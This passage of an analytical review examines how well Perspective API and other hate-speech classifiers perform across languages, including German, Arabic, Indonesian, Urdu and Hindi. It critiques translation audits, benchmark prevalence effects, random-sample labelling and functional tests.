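In Jigsaw's own test, Perspective had an AUC of 0.888 for Portuguese. The labels probably explain part of the gap between that and 0.744. The Portuguese tweets are labelled for hate speech, while the English collection originally had 21,720 toxic tweets out of 25,000, so many that they must include a lot of ordinary offensive language, which is easier to detect. One of the Portuguese tweets that Perspective missed claims, without using any rude words, that there are countless terrorists among refugees. This is hateful, but not the kind of remark that Perspective's definition of toxicity emphasises. Other tweets labelled as hate speech look harmless, such as one that translates as "This is unfair!"

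Buzelin and colleagues also trained a Portuguese BERT model on tweets from the same collection, and its AUC exceeded Perspective's after only 100 examples. They conclude that custom models suit Portuguese better. That is good advice for researchers whose labels match their research question, but the result is weaker as evidence about Perspective, because only the custom model was trained on this collection's definition of hate speech. A similar model for English never matched Perspective, even with almost all the training data.

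The study therefore confounds language with dataset. It does show that Jigsaw's AUC for a language may not hold for other texts in that language.

### What AUC leaves out

Even a perfect AUC in every language would not make scores comparable between languages, because an AUC stays the same when every score in a language rises but their order doesn't change. Suppose 2% of comments in one language score above 0.7 and 6% score above 0.49. Replacing every score with its square root would raise 0.49 to 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag 6% of comments instead of 2%. An AUC that compared toxic comments in one language with harmless ones in another would reveal such a shift, but Lees and colleagues do not report one.

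Buzelin and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.48 in Portuguese and 0.59 in English, which hints that Perspective API's scores are on different scales in the two languages. The share of toxic tweets was the same in both collections, so it cannot explain the gap, but different definitions of a toxic tweet could. To separate the effect of language from that of content, researchers need to test the same content in two languages.

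### German tweets and their translations

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) tested how Perspective API handles German, using three sets of text. The first was a roughly random sample of 2.67 million tweets from eleven European countries between 2018 and 2021, of which 733,451 came from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The second contained 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The third contained the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English, along with similar numbers of summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

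German came out higher in every comparison of tweets:

| Texts | Median score, German | Median score, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from German-speaking countries and from the others | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets, German and Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Users in the vaccine debate (average over each user's tweets) | 0.212 | 0.048 |
| German vaccine tweets and their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

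The first three rows could mean that German speakers are ruder on Twitter, but the last row is harder to explain that way because it compares tweets with translations meant to have the same content. Nogara and colleagues translated the tweets with Argos Translate, an open-source program, and scored both versions. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the median score difference between a German tweet and its translation was 0.085. The difference for Italian tweets was about zero.

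The researchers describe a difference of 0.085 between German and English scores as German messages being "8.5% more toxic", and Lee repeats the percentage in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, an article from one of the institutes behind the study. But 0.085 is a difference on a scale from 0 to 1, not a percentage increase. A tweet that scores 0.04 in English and 0.125 in German scores about three times as high in German. Since most tweets score close to zero, "8.5%" makes the relative gap sound far smaller than it is.

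Nogara and colleagues then simulated a platform that removes everything above a threshold. At 0.7, it would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across the range of thresholds, the median increase in removals was 430% for tweets and 410% for users, or slightly more than five times as many. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Nogara and colleagues describe this as "four times more". Lee applies the fourfold figure to the default threshold, but the preprint's figure for that threshold is tenfold. The simulation clearly removes more in German, but the exact multiples deserve little trust because very few English translations can have scored above 0.7 in a sample of this size.

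A tweet's German score tends to correlate with the gap between that score and its English translation's score, because the gap is calculated from the German score. The correlation of 0.9 that Nogara and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that the bias grows with toxicity. If the German and English scores were completely unrelated and the German ones had twice the standard deviation, the correlation would still be 0.89. The removal counts are better evidence that the gap persists at the top of the scale.

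The German scores also spiked at a few exact values, identical to eight decimal places, while scores for other languages formed a smooth curve. The ten most common values made up more than 10% of all German scores. Nogara and colleagues found no cause in the text. German tweets had the same spikes with or without letters such as ä and ü, and tweets in Swedish, which also uses ä, had none. Two classifiers used to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated scores did no better than chance.

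A fault in how Jigsaw normalises the model's raw output before returning it could explain this pattern. A step-shaped conversion would give a range of raw values the same final score. This is a guess that only Jigsaw could confirm.

The German Wikipedia summaries had similar spikes and scored higher than the English ones. The Arabic, Chinese and Japanese summaries had no spikes, which suggests that a non-Latin script does not cause them. This does not show that Perspective scores Arabic comments reliably. The Arabic summaries covered different articles from the English ones, so their score levels are not comparable, and encyclopedia prose contains hardly any of the insults, dialect or sarcasm that make Arabic comments difficult. Nogara and colleagues did not test Indonesian or Hindi.

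These errors can end up in published findings. Nogara and colleagues point to an earlier study that used Perspective on Telegram messages about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and found German and Portuguese messages more toxic than English ones. That may be true, but Perspective's bias alone would make the German messages score higher than the English ones.

They also cite a test on hand-labelled German Telegram messages, in which Perspective had an F1 of 0.535 for abusive messages and a custom classifier had 0.548. By that measure Perspective's performance in German looked ordinary, and a researcher who relied on the comparison would have had no warning about the scale.

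### Whether translation softens the text

The translation test could be misleading because the software may lose swear words and slang. If it does, the English versions are milder than the originals, and Perspective's lower scores for them are correct.

If Perspective scores German higher than equally toxic English by *b* (the language bias), and translation lowers a score by *c* (the softening), then German originals will score *b* + *c* higher than their English translations. German translations of English originals will score *b* − *c* higher than the originals, because the German version is now the softened one. The average of the two gaps is *b*, provided that translation softens equally in both directions. For instance, gaps of 0.09 and 0.03 would mean a bias of 0.06 and a softening of 0.03.

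Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, so that any softening common to the two translations would cancel out. They report results similar to those of the first test but give no figures. Softening could explain these results only if the translation software left the tweets ruder in German than in English, which seems unlikely.

Their other reply is that Italian tweets kept their scores when translated into English. This is weaker on its own, since the program might translate Italian better than German. But the spikes do not depend on translation, and Wikipedia summaries contain few swear words that translation could remove. Together, the evidence for a bias against German is strong, though the size of the bias remains uncertain.

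This kind of translation audit shows that the same message gets a different score when its language changes. That is reason enough for a platform to stop applying one threshold to all languages. The audit can't show which score is right, because nobody in the study judged whether the tweets were toxic. German looks like the outlier because its scores differ from those for Italian and also from those for the other European countries. With only two languages to compare, an auditor could not tell whether one scored too high or the other too low.

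The method also assumes that an accurate translation should be as toxic as the original. That is reasonable for German and English vaccine tweets, but less so for languages in which the choice of pronoun can be an insult, or in which a remark about someone's mother or religion is more offensive than in English. In those cases, a good classifier should give the two versions different scores, but the audit would count the difference as bias.

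Translation software may also garble key words in dialectal Arabic, or in Urdu and Hindi written in Latin letters. Buzelin and colleagues cite a study of identical texts in Portuguese and English, which found that Perspective works better on text in its original language. Perspective doesn't support Urdu, and translating Urdu comments into English for it will probably lose some accuracy.

Researchers cannot use a gap between two scores to correct a percentage of flagged comments, because the correction requires the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, which they could estimate from a hand-labelled sample.

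### One service, several models

Perspective was probably several models in 2022, although Nogara and colleagues call it a multilingual model. According to Lees and colleagues, the December 2021 launch moved ten languages to the new model: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish stayed on earlier models that Jigsaw had trained separately for each language. (An appendix also lists Russian under the new model.) Jigsaw planned to move the rest over time, but there seems to be no public record of when German moved.

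Nogara and colleagues scored their first set of tweets in September 2022 and the other texts in the last four months of 2023. If German still had its own model then, a defect in that model may have caused the spikes, which would then have no bearing on Arabic, Hindi or Indonesian. If German had already moved to the system that served those languages, that system was producing the spikes. The spikes appeared in both rounds of scoring, which suggests either that German had not moved between the rounds or that the fault lay outside the model.

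The same uncertainty affects comparisons with English. A researcher who scored Indonesian and English comments in early 2022 used two different classifiers under one name, unless they requested the experimental attribute that gave English scores from the new model. The two English models had nearly the same AUC, 0.977 and 0.974, but a given score did not necessarily mean the same thing in both.

### Single words and identities

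Other audits change one word and compare the scores. The best-known example for Hindi comes from Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. They put a common Hindi obscenity before "let it go!" and got a toxicity score of 0.10. With the equivalent English obscenity, the score was 0.97.

Hartmann and colleagues cite this pair as evidence of bias across languages, but the result is narrower than that. The Hindi word was in Latin letters in an otherwise English sentence, and Ghosh and colleagues published the test in April 2021, eight months before Perspective supported Hindi or Hinglish. The test showed that the English model handled a Hindi word very badly, which matters because many Indians mix Hindi into English like this. It didn't cover the model that Jigsaw later launched for Hindi and Hinglish.

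The larger study behind the example found errors in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues analyzed 73 million tweets from seven countries where many people tweet in English, including India and Pakistan. For each country, they looked for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective scored as toxic, which gave 666 terms for India and 616 for Pakistan. They then replaced "person" in 33 sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", with the nouns and names among these terms, and grouped the words by how they changed the scores.

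In India, words such as "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist" raised toxicity scores, most of all for sentences in the middle of the range. "You are a Tamilian!", about people from the state of Tamil Nadu, scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. Other words had too little effect. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, scored 0.18, but the same sentence scored 0.71 with the slur spelt out as "prostitutes in the press".

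Ghosh and colleagues also asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group of words that included "muslim" and "hindu" no more offensive than the group that barely changed the score. So for Indian English, the classifier was likely to flag harmless talk about religion and miss local abuse. The average score for Indian comments could still look normal because these two errors partly cancel out.

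In *Automated moderation tool from Google*, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch describes testing Perspective API on 198 phrases in English, French and German. A harmless sentence in which the writer offers a story "as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.05 in French and 0.71 in German. A platform that removed comments scoring above 0.7 would remove only the German version.

Translation can soften little in such short sentences, so this result agrees with the German results of Nogara and colleagues. The differences between identities were also largest in German, which means that the German model did more than add a fixed amount to every score. The sentence scored lower in French than in English, so English text does not always get the lowest score. AlgorithmWatch suspects that different training data for each language caused the differences. That would fit with separately trained models, but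 Google did not answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions.

All these tests use sentences that researchers wrote to provoke an error. They show that the error exists and often suggest its cause, but they cannot measure how common it is, because few real comments resemble test sentences such as "You are a Tamilian!"

### Scores that changed without notice

An audit also describes the service only as it was on the day of the test. When *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored the sentence openings of *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. This is a 46% fall, although the paper's text, and later papers that cite it, give 49%. Only 232 openings had moved from harmless to toxic.

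The number of sentences counted as toxic fell more at a higher threshold. The dataset originally held about 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of the toxicity scale. After the same text was rescored, the number above 0.5 had halved, but the number above 0.75 had dropped by almost four fifths, to 5,228.

Some of these changes were recent. In April 2023, the same study rescored the output of the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models that was then about six months old. The toxicity figures of 13 models changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The score for one method of making language models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of the method's publication. The study found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

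All of this was English text, and no comparable rescoring of Arabic, Hindi or Indonesian text appears to exist. Comparisons between languages can mislead because Jigsaw may update its models for different languages at different times. The 2021 launch changed the models for some languages but not others. If Jigsaw retrained the English model one month and left the Indonesian model as it was, English speakers would appear to become more polite than Indonesians in a chart of monthly average scores, even if nobody had changed how they wrote.

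The study recommends that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add new results. A researcher comparing languages would need one such set for each language. For data already scored, the best remaining safeguard is the date of scoring, which many papers do not report.

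## Random samples of real posts labelled by native speakers

Researchers need a random sample of posts, labelled by people who speak the language, to measure how often a classifier errs on what people actually post. Such samples are scarce because hate speech is rare. If 3 posts in 1,000 are hateful, an annotator has to read over 300 on average to find one.

Dataset builders therefore often keep only tweets that contain known "hate words", which leaves out hate expressed in other words, according to *Addressing Content Selection Bias in Creating Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. The study used methods from search-engine research to build a broader collection, and existing classifiers were less accurate on it.

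### One day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a collection of all public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya).

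Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive (abusive or profane, but not aimed at a protected group) or neutral. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful; the share was 0.3% for tweets in Indonesian and 1.7% for tweets from India.

A later study by the same team, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), draws on a larger sample of tweets from the same day. Of its 540,000 tweets, 360,000 came from plain random samples of 30,000 per language or country, and the rest came from samples that favoured tweets with many likes, replies and shares. The annotators used a narrower definition of hate speech, taken from Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. The share of tweets labelled hateful fell to 0.29% on average, 0.12% in Indonesian and 0.56% in India.

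Most of that fall must come from the change in definition, because the sampling day and method stayed the same. Anyone who quotes a percentage of hateful posts in a language therefore needs to give the definition too. The percentage for India stays well above the one for Indonesian under both definitions, and classifier error can't explain that difference because people labelled the posts.

The labels also have weaknesses. In the 2026 audit, agreement between annotators was only moderate, at 0.43 for Arabic and Indonesian, 0.42 for English and 0.63 for India (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first author reviewed every tweet that had at least one vote for "hateful". Tonneau and colleagues give the votes for 423 hateful tweets. All three annotators had chosen "hateful" for 103 of these and only one had for 169, so many final labels came from discussion or review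 rather than a majority. Having a single reviewer helps to keep the standard constant across languages, but that person's misreadings can affect the labels in all of them. Three annotators also can't cover all the Arabic dialects in which people tweet.

### Why benchmark scores are so much higher

*HateDay* measured classifiers' average precision on three kinds of test. The classifiers averaged 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests, which are short sentences written to check one ability at a time, such as telling a slur from a sentence that condemns the slur. On the random sample of real tweets, they averaged 9.4%.

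Average precision depends heavily on how common hate is in the test set, so a lower score on real posts than on laboratory test sets doesn't by itself show that the classifiers fail on real posts. A classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts. It would score about 70% on a test set that is 70% hateful, but only 0.7% on the *HateDay* tweets. A score of 9.4% on those tweets is therefore about 13 times what chance would produce.

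Suppose a classifier catches half of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a dataset where 25% of posts are hateful, 94% of its flags are correct. In a random sample where 0.7% are hateful, only 26% of its flags are correct, even though it is just as good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

If the scores of hateful and other texts form two bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier, then by a rough calculation a classifier with an average precision of 9.4% at a prevalence of 0.7% would reach about 40% on a dataset with 6% hateful texts. Many academic datasets contain more hate than that. The lower prevalence could therefore explain the fall from 40% to 9.4%, even if the classifiers rank real posts as well as benchmark posts.

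For a moderator, though, the low figure is the relevant one, because it reflects how common toxic posts actually are. A platform that trusted the benchmark score and removed tweets automatically would remove far more legitimate speech than it expected.

### Perspective's results by language

Both studies tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, the attribute closest to hate speech, rather than its toxicity score. The table shows the average precision of the identity attack score and the number of hateful tweets in each 2026 random sample of 30,000.

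| Sample | Average precision, *HateDay* | Average precision, 2026 audit | Hateful tweets, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | 31% | 181 |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 28% | 97 |
| German | 18.8% | 12% | 74 |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 8% | 37 |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 8% | 76 |
| English | 10.1% | 11% | 58 |
| India | 42.9% | 28% | 167 |

*HateDay*, by Tonneau and colleagues, mainly finds that detection is worse in non-European languages, with an average precision of 9.3% against 23.1% in European ones. English does not fit this pattern well. Although it is by far the best-resourced language, its figure is slightly below those for Arabic and Indonesian, and the highest figure comes from India.

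India's average precision is higher than Indonesian's largely because a larger share of its tweets are hateful. Under the bell-curve assumption, a classifier with an average precision of 43% when 1.7% of tweets are hateful, as in India, would have about 19% when 0.3% are, as in Indonesian, even if it separated hateful tweets from others equally well. That accounts for about three quarters of the gap. When the narrower definition cut India's hateful share to 0.56%, the 2026 audit found an average precision of 28%, close to the roughly 27% that the same calculation predicts.

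A fairer test of the European gap is to compare languages in which hate is about equally common. The 2026 figures allow three such comparisons:

- Arabic and German both have about 0.25% hateful tweets, and Perspective's average precision is 8% in Arabic and 12% in German.
- Indonesian has 0.12% and Portuguese 0.11%, with average precisions of 8% and 21%.
- Turkish has 0.50% and French 0.60%, with average precisions of 2% and 31%.

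Results are better for the European language in each comparison, so prevalence cannot fully explain the gaps. But Perspective does not support Turkish, so its failure there is unsurprising, and the Arabic gap is only four points.

The Indonesian figure rests on only 37 hateful tweets, so each one contributes at most 2.7 points to the average precision. A classifier that ranked three of them first and the other 34 last would score 8%. The sample is too small to show whether Perspective detects hate better in English or in Indonesian. Jigsaw's own, much larger test found that Perspective performed clearly better in English, but that test was for toxicity, not hate.

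Differences within English are about as large as those between languages. In the 2026 audit, the best classifier reached an average precision of 5% in Nigeria, 7% in the United States, 10% in Kenya and 28% in India. India's higher score is partly explained by a higher prevalence of hateful tweets, since the other three countries had between 51 and 59 each. Even so, researchers can infer little about a classifier's performance on Nigerian tweets from testing it on American ones.

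Label quality doesn't seem to explain the ranking either. Annotators agreed most on Turkish posts (0.65), where Perspective did worst, and least on Spanish posts (0.36), where it did well.

The share of tweets that classifiers flag can be a misleading measure of hate, as a side analysis in the 2026 audit suggests. Tonneau and colleagues used their hand-labelled tweets to set a threshold for each language, then applied it to other tweets by the same users, with a different classifier for German. Among the 4,221 users whose hand-labelled tweet was neutral and whose accounts had stayed open, the classifiers flagged an average of 11% of each user's other tweets as hateful. These users are not a random sample, but the general rate estimated from hand labels is near 0.3%, so nearly all of those flags must be false alarms. A comparison of hate across languages based on such flags would mostly reflect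 the classifiers' false-positive rates.

### Offensive words and unfamiliar targets

Rude language is the largest single cause of the many wrong flags. In the 2026 audit, offensive tweets without a protected target made up an average of 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets in each language, and they often outnumbered the hateful ones. Classifiers also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate speech to report or condemn it. Academic datasets contain a smaller share of offensive tweets without a protected target than real feeds do, so they are a weaker test of whether classifiers can tell offensive tweets from hateful ones.

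To explain the differences in classifier performance between languages, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups targeted by hateful posts in academic training data with those targeted in their one-day sample of tweets. Classifiers performed better in languages where the targets matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data in a language had no significant relationship with performance.

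This is plausible because a model trained mainly on attacks against one minority has had few examples of the slurs and insinuations that people use against another. It also matches what Ghosh and colleagues found when Perspective missed an Indian slur for journalists. If it is right, 5,000 labelled comments about the groups that a language's speakers attack will improve moderation in that language more than another 50,000 that don't focus on those groups.

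However, the study has at most twelve samples to correlate, so its statistics are weak. A true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9 could easily produce the observed 0.76, and a correlation between data volume and performance would have to exceed 0.58 to be significant. The study therefore gives decent evidence that the targets matter, but very weak evidence that the amount of data doesn't. No one can make the same comparison for Perspective, because Jigsaw trained it on private comments. Researchers have tested other causes of error more directly by varying one factor at a time.

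*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with a representative sample of Nigerian tweets, supports the case for local data. The best detection depended on training a language model further on Nigerian tweets and then on Nigerian hate speech labels. Performance under real conditions was still modest.

### How much people would have to read

A classifier too inaccurate to remove posts by itself may still help decide which posts a person should read first. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this by ranking the tweets in each sample by score and counting how many hateful ones appeared near the top. Moderators who read the top 1% would find 20 to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least the top 10%.

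Reading 1% of tweets at random would find 1% of the hate, so the ranking lets a moderator find 20 to 40 times as much in the same time. But the 2026 audit's figures imply about 12 million original Arabic tweets on the day. At the audit's assumed pace of 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, reading 1% of them once would take 150 people, and reading 10% would take 1,500. *NaijaHate* estimates that moderators in Nigeria would have to review about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to deal with 60% of hateful content.

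The 2026 audit ranks tweets by their hate score multiplied by a measure of their likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, so moderators see popular tweets first. This saves work because two thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in those ten minutes, while the most popular 11% got 80% of the reactions. Tonneau and colleagues then used Twitter's reported numbers of moderators, assuming that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. On average, this workforce could prevent 24.5% of reactions to hateful tweets in the six languages with published staff numbers. The figure was reasonably high for English, French and German but close to zero for Arabic. Twitter published no staff numbers for Indonesian.

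The company would have to spend an estimated 7.9% of its 2021 revenue to prevent 80% of reactions in all eight languages. An earlier version of the paper put the cost at 2.9%, so the estimate is sensitive to how the simulation works. The estimate is also optimistic, because the simulated reviewers never make mistakes and the simulation ranks tweets by the same ten minutes of reactions that it then counts as prevented. A real platform can't prevent the reactions it uses to pick tweets for review, because they have already happened.

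Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German to achieve a similar result, because there are more Arabic tweets and the classifier ranks them less accurately. If a platform gives every language the same number of moderators per post, users of languages with poor classifiers will still see more hate.

### Newer models, and the missing Hindi and Urdu samples

Besides Perspective, *HateDay* tested small open-source language models that were the most popular in each language as of 2024 but are now old. The 2026 audit also tested GPT-5.1, a far larger model from OpenAI, giving it a written definition of hate speech but no labelled examples. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate speech in every language, but with very low precision.

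The instructions given to GPT-5.1 may explain some of its false positives. It was told to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, whereas the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence, so a model that followed its instructions perfectly would still have flagged tweets that the annotators had called harmless. GPT-5.1 also gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so nobody could raise the threshold to trade some sensitivity for precision. The test is therefore a poor guide to what current models could do with better instructions.

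None of these studies sampled Hindi or Urdu. The Indian sample is in English, because the team wanted to compare four countries while keeping the language the same. Its average precision of 42.9% is therefore evidence about Indian English and does not support Perspective's Hindi scores.

The nearest equivalent for Hindi is *PoliWAM* (2020), a study of political discussion on WhatsApp in India. Eight native Hindi speakers labelled 3,848 messages, drawn at random from about 48,000, for language, political leaning and malicious content, including offensive messages. Hindi was the most common language. The study shows that random sampling is feasible in Hindi, but its sample is limited to political discussions and messages of at most 150 characters. No comparable sample seems to exist for Urdu, and nobody appears to have published Perspective's error rates on a random sample of posts in either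 language. The evidence on classifiers for both languages comes from purpose-built test sets, which have the prevalence and selection problems that *HateDay* exposed.

Perspective's main toxicity score has not been tested on the random samples, even for Arabic and Indonesian. The labels could be used to test it, since hateful and offensive tweets together come close to what Jigsaw means by toxic. Including offensive tweets, which are more common than hateful ones, would also make the estimates steadier. But the 2026 audit's public files identify tweets only by number, so a researcher would have to retrieve the texts from X, where some are no longer available, and score them before Perspective closes.

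## Labelled test sets in Indonesian, Arabic, Urdu and Hindi

Random samples of posts are rare, so most evidence on classifiers in these four languages comes from purpose-built test sets. Researchers usually search for posts likely to contain abuse, ask speakers of the language to label them, train a classifier on most of the posts and test it on the rest. The score measures how well the classifier reproduces those labels on similar posts. Scores from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because newer models are much more capable, but researchers can still test those models on the labelled posts.

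### Indonesian

Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) gathered texts for *IndoToxic2024* from Facebook, Instagram, X and a fact-checking project in the months before Indonesia's 2024 presidential election. They searched for words used to attack minorities, including Shia Muslims, Christians, Chinese Indonesians, and disabled and LGBTQ+ people. Nineteen annotators, many of them nominated by these groups, produced 43,692 labelled entries, of which 6,894 (16%) are toxic.

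The annotators found it hard to agree and needed three rounds of practice, covering 449 texts, to reach an agreement of 0.61. They worked independently after that, so the figure applies to the practice texts and not to the bulk of the dataset.

Male annotators labelled 19.3% of their texts toxic and female annotators 13%, which Susanto and colleagues take as a sign that identity affects judgement. But there were only six men and thirteen women, so a few strict annotators could have produced the gap. Agreement was also similar between a man and a woman (0.58), two women (0.61) and two men (0.54). Religion may matter more for some texts, as all the Christian annotators, and no others, considered one text hateful.

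IndoBERTweet, a BERT model trained on Indonesian tweets, reached a macro F1 of 0.72 after further training on this dataset. GPT-3.5 reached 0.63 when given only a one-line question about each text. SeaLLM, a language model for Southeast Asia, reached 0.52. IndoBERTweet had the advantage of learning from labels by the same annotators who labelled the test texts, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the result doesn't show that a small Indonesian model would beat a current general one.

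Older Indonesian test sets can make classifiers look better than they are. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a survey of hate speech datasets, describes one with 713 tweets about the 2017 election for governor of Jakarta. Its creators discarded every tweet on which annotators disagreed, so agreement is 100% and the set doesn't test classifiers on borderline cases. A larger set of 13,169 tweets from 2019 is still in use. *CultureConverse* (2026), a benchmark for East and Southeast Asia, draws on it and on a successor to *IndoToxic2024*.

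### Arabic

Arabic test sets often mix dialects and sometimes include translated English. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to rewrite rude texts politely. For the Arabic data, the organisers combined posts in Levantine and Tunisian dialects with an Arabic translation of Jigsaw's English comments. A classifier could do well on the translated part and badly on the Tunisian part, and a single Arabic score would hide the difference.

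Newer sets are small or rely on few annotators. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, lists a 2025 collection of 5,240 Arabic and Urdu tweets with annotator agreement of 0.85. *ToxiREX* (2026) labels toxic comments in the context of their conversations, which matters for sarcasm and replies. Its three Arabic annotators are all undergraduates in computer science or artificial intelligence, who may miss insults that older people or speakers of other dialects would recognise.

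### Urdu

The most recent set in Urdu script, from *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (Malik, 2026), contains 7,604 comments from the Facebook pages of Pakistani news outlets, political parties and public figures. Three native speakers relabelled an earlier version of the set and changed 6.6% of the labels. Their agreement was 0.90, far above the roughly 0.4 that annotators reached on random tweets in Arabic and Indonesian. The difference is probably due to comments that are easier to judge or guidelines that are clearer, rather than to Urdu speakers agreeing so much more about insults.

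MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, labelled 87% of the test comments correctly after training on this set. By design, half the comments in the set are offensive. If MuRIL flagged 87% of offensive comments and 13% of harmless ones on a page where 5% of comments were offensive, only about a quarter of the comments it flagged would be offensive.

Malik also estimated how much each word contributed to MuRIL's decisions. Slurs were among the words that contributed most, as they should be, but so were some function words and the political vocabulary of the source pages. The set was drawn from a pool of comments, more than a third of which came from the page of one party, PTI. MuRIL may therefore have learned that comments about certain politicians tend to be offensive. That shortcut would help on this test set but not on a cricket page, and on a political page it could lead to the removal of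 harmless criticism.

The texts are also tidier than the comments a moderation system would have to handle. The researchers filled in missing letters and words, translated some English words into Urdu and removed hashtags and punctuation.

Other Urdu sets have similar limits:

- *Overview of Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu at FIRE 2021* (2022) describes a competition with 3,500 tweets, half of them abusive, and a second set of 9,950, of which 18% are threatening. The annotators were Pakistani native speakers aged 20 to 35 with at least a master's degree.
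- *MUTEX* (2026) marks the toxic words within 14,342 texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube. Agreement was 0.82, and 54% of the texts are toxic.
- *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* (2021) covers 5,000 tweets in Latin letters. Its author was one of the two annotators. In one check their agreement was 0.87, but it fell to 0.71 when they had to separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones.

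### Hindi

HASOC, a series of competitions on hate speech in Indian and European languages, released a widely used Hindi set in 2019 that divides hostile posts into hateful, offensive and profane. Dementieva and colleagues took 2,328 offensive and profane posts from it for their Hindi texts. They left out the hateful ones because their task was to remove rude words while keeping the message. They also shortened the longest posts by hand. A high score on their Hindi texts is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier finds hate speech. Because the posts have been public since 2019, they may also be in the training data of newer language models, which would inflate those models' scores.

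In *UnityAI-Guard*, Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025) built a larger test set that covers Hindi and Urdu, with 5,000 texts in each language, half toxic and half neutral. Two student volunteers per language, all native speakers, checked the texts. The researchers tested three models before and after training them on tens of thousands of labelled texts in the relevant language. The table gives the F1 score for toxic texts.

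| Model | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, untrained | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), untrained | 31.9% | 35.7% |
| Aya Expanse (8B), untrained | 73.6% | 61.9% |
| mBERT, trained | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), trained | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Aya Expanse (8B), trained | 86.0% | 87.6% |

The untrained mBERT's F1 of 67.2% in Urdu is no evidence that it can detect toxicity, since a program that flagged every text in these sets would get 66.7%. The model flagged 97% of the toxic texts and 92% of the harmless ones. Beniwal and colleagues call this a zero-shot result, but it doesn't measure transfer from another language, because the model had never learned to label toxicity in any language.

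Beniwal and colleagues automatically counted any text with certain toxic words as toxic, which may also have inflated the trained models' scores. A model that memorised those words would score well, even if it flagged people who quoted an insult to complain about it.

### Functional tests

Functional tests check one ability at a time, often with pairs of sentences such as "I hate Muslims" and "I don't hate Muslims". Only the first is hateful. A classifier that reacts to "hate" next to the name of a religious group will flag both, so it passes the test for explicit hatred but fails the one for negation.

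Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) wrote 36,582 such test sentences in ten languages for *Multilingual HateCheck*, with the help of native speakers. The Arabic sentences are in the Egyptian dialect, and the Hindi ones are in Latin script. They tested an XLM-R model trained on hate speech labels in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese only, so its Arabic and Hindi results are zero-shot. The table shows how often the model flagged four kinds of sentence.

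| Kind of sentence | Should it be flagged? | Flagged in Arabic | Flagged in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative feelings about a group | Yes | 83% | 75% |
| A hateful statement with a negation | No | 82% | 90% |
| A neutral statement that names a group | No | 56% | 51% |
| A quotation of hate speech that condemns it | No | 90% | 83% |

In both languages, the model flagged text that condemned hate more often than text that expressed it. A platform that used this model to remove posts would have removed many by minorities and their defenders. The model is from 2022 and newer ones do better, but the same test would reveal this fault in any classifier.

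This was hard to predict from scores on ordinary test sets. In Spanish, one of its training languages, the model had a macro F1 of 85% on tweets from the collection it was trained on, but only 70% on the functional tests. It scored 72% on the functional tests in Mandarin, for which it had no labelled training data.

*HateCheckHIn* (2022) adds six tests for Hindi that involve more than one language. All the models it tested did very poorly on them.

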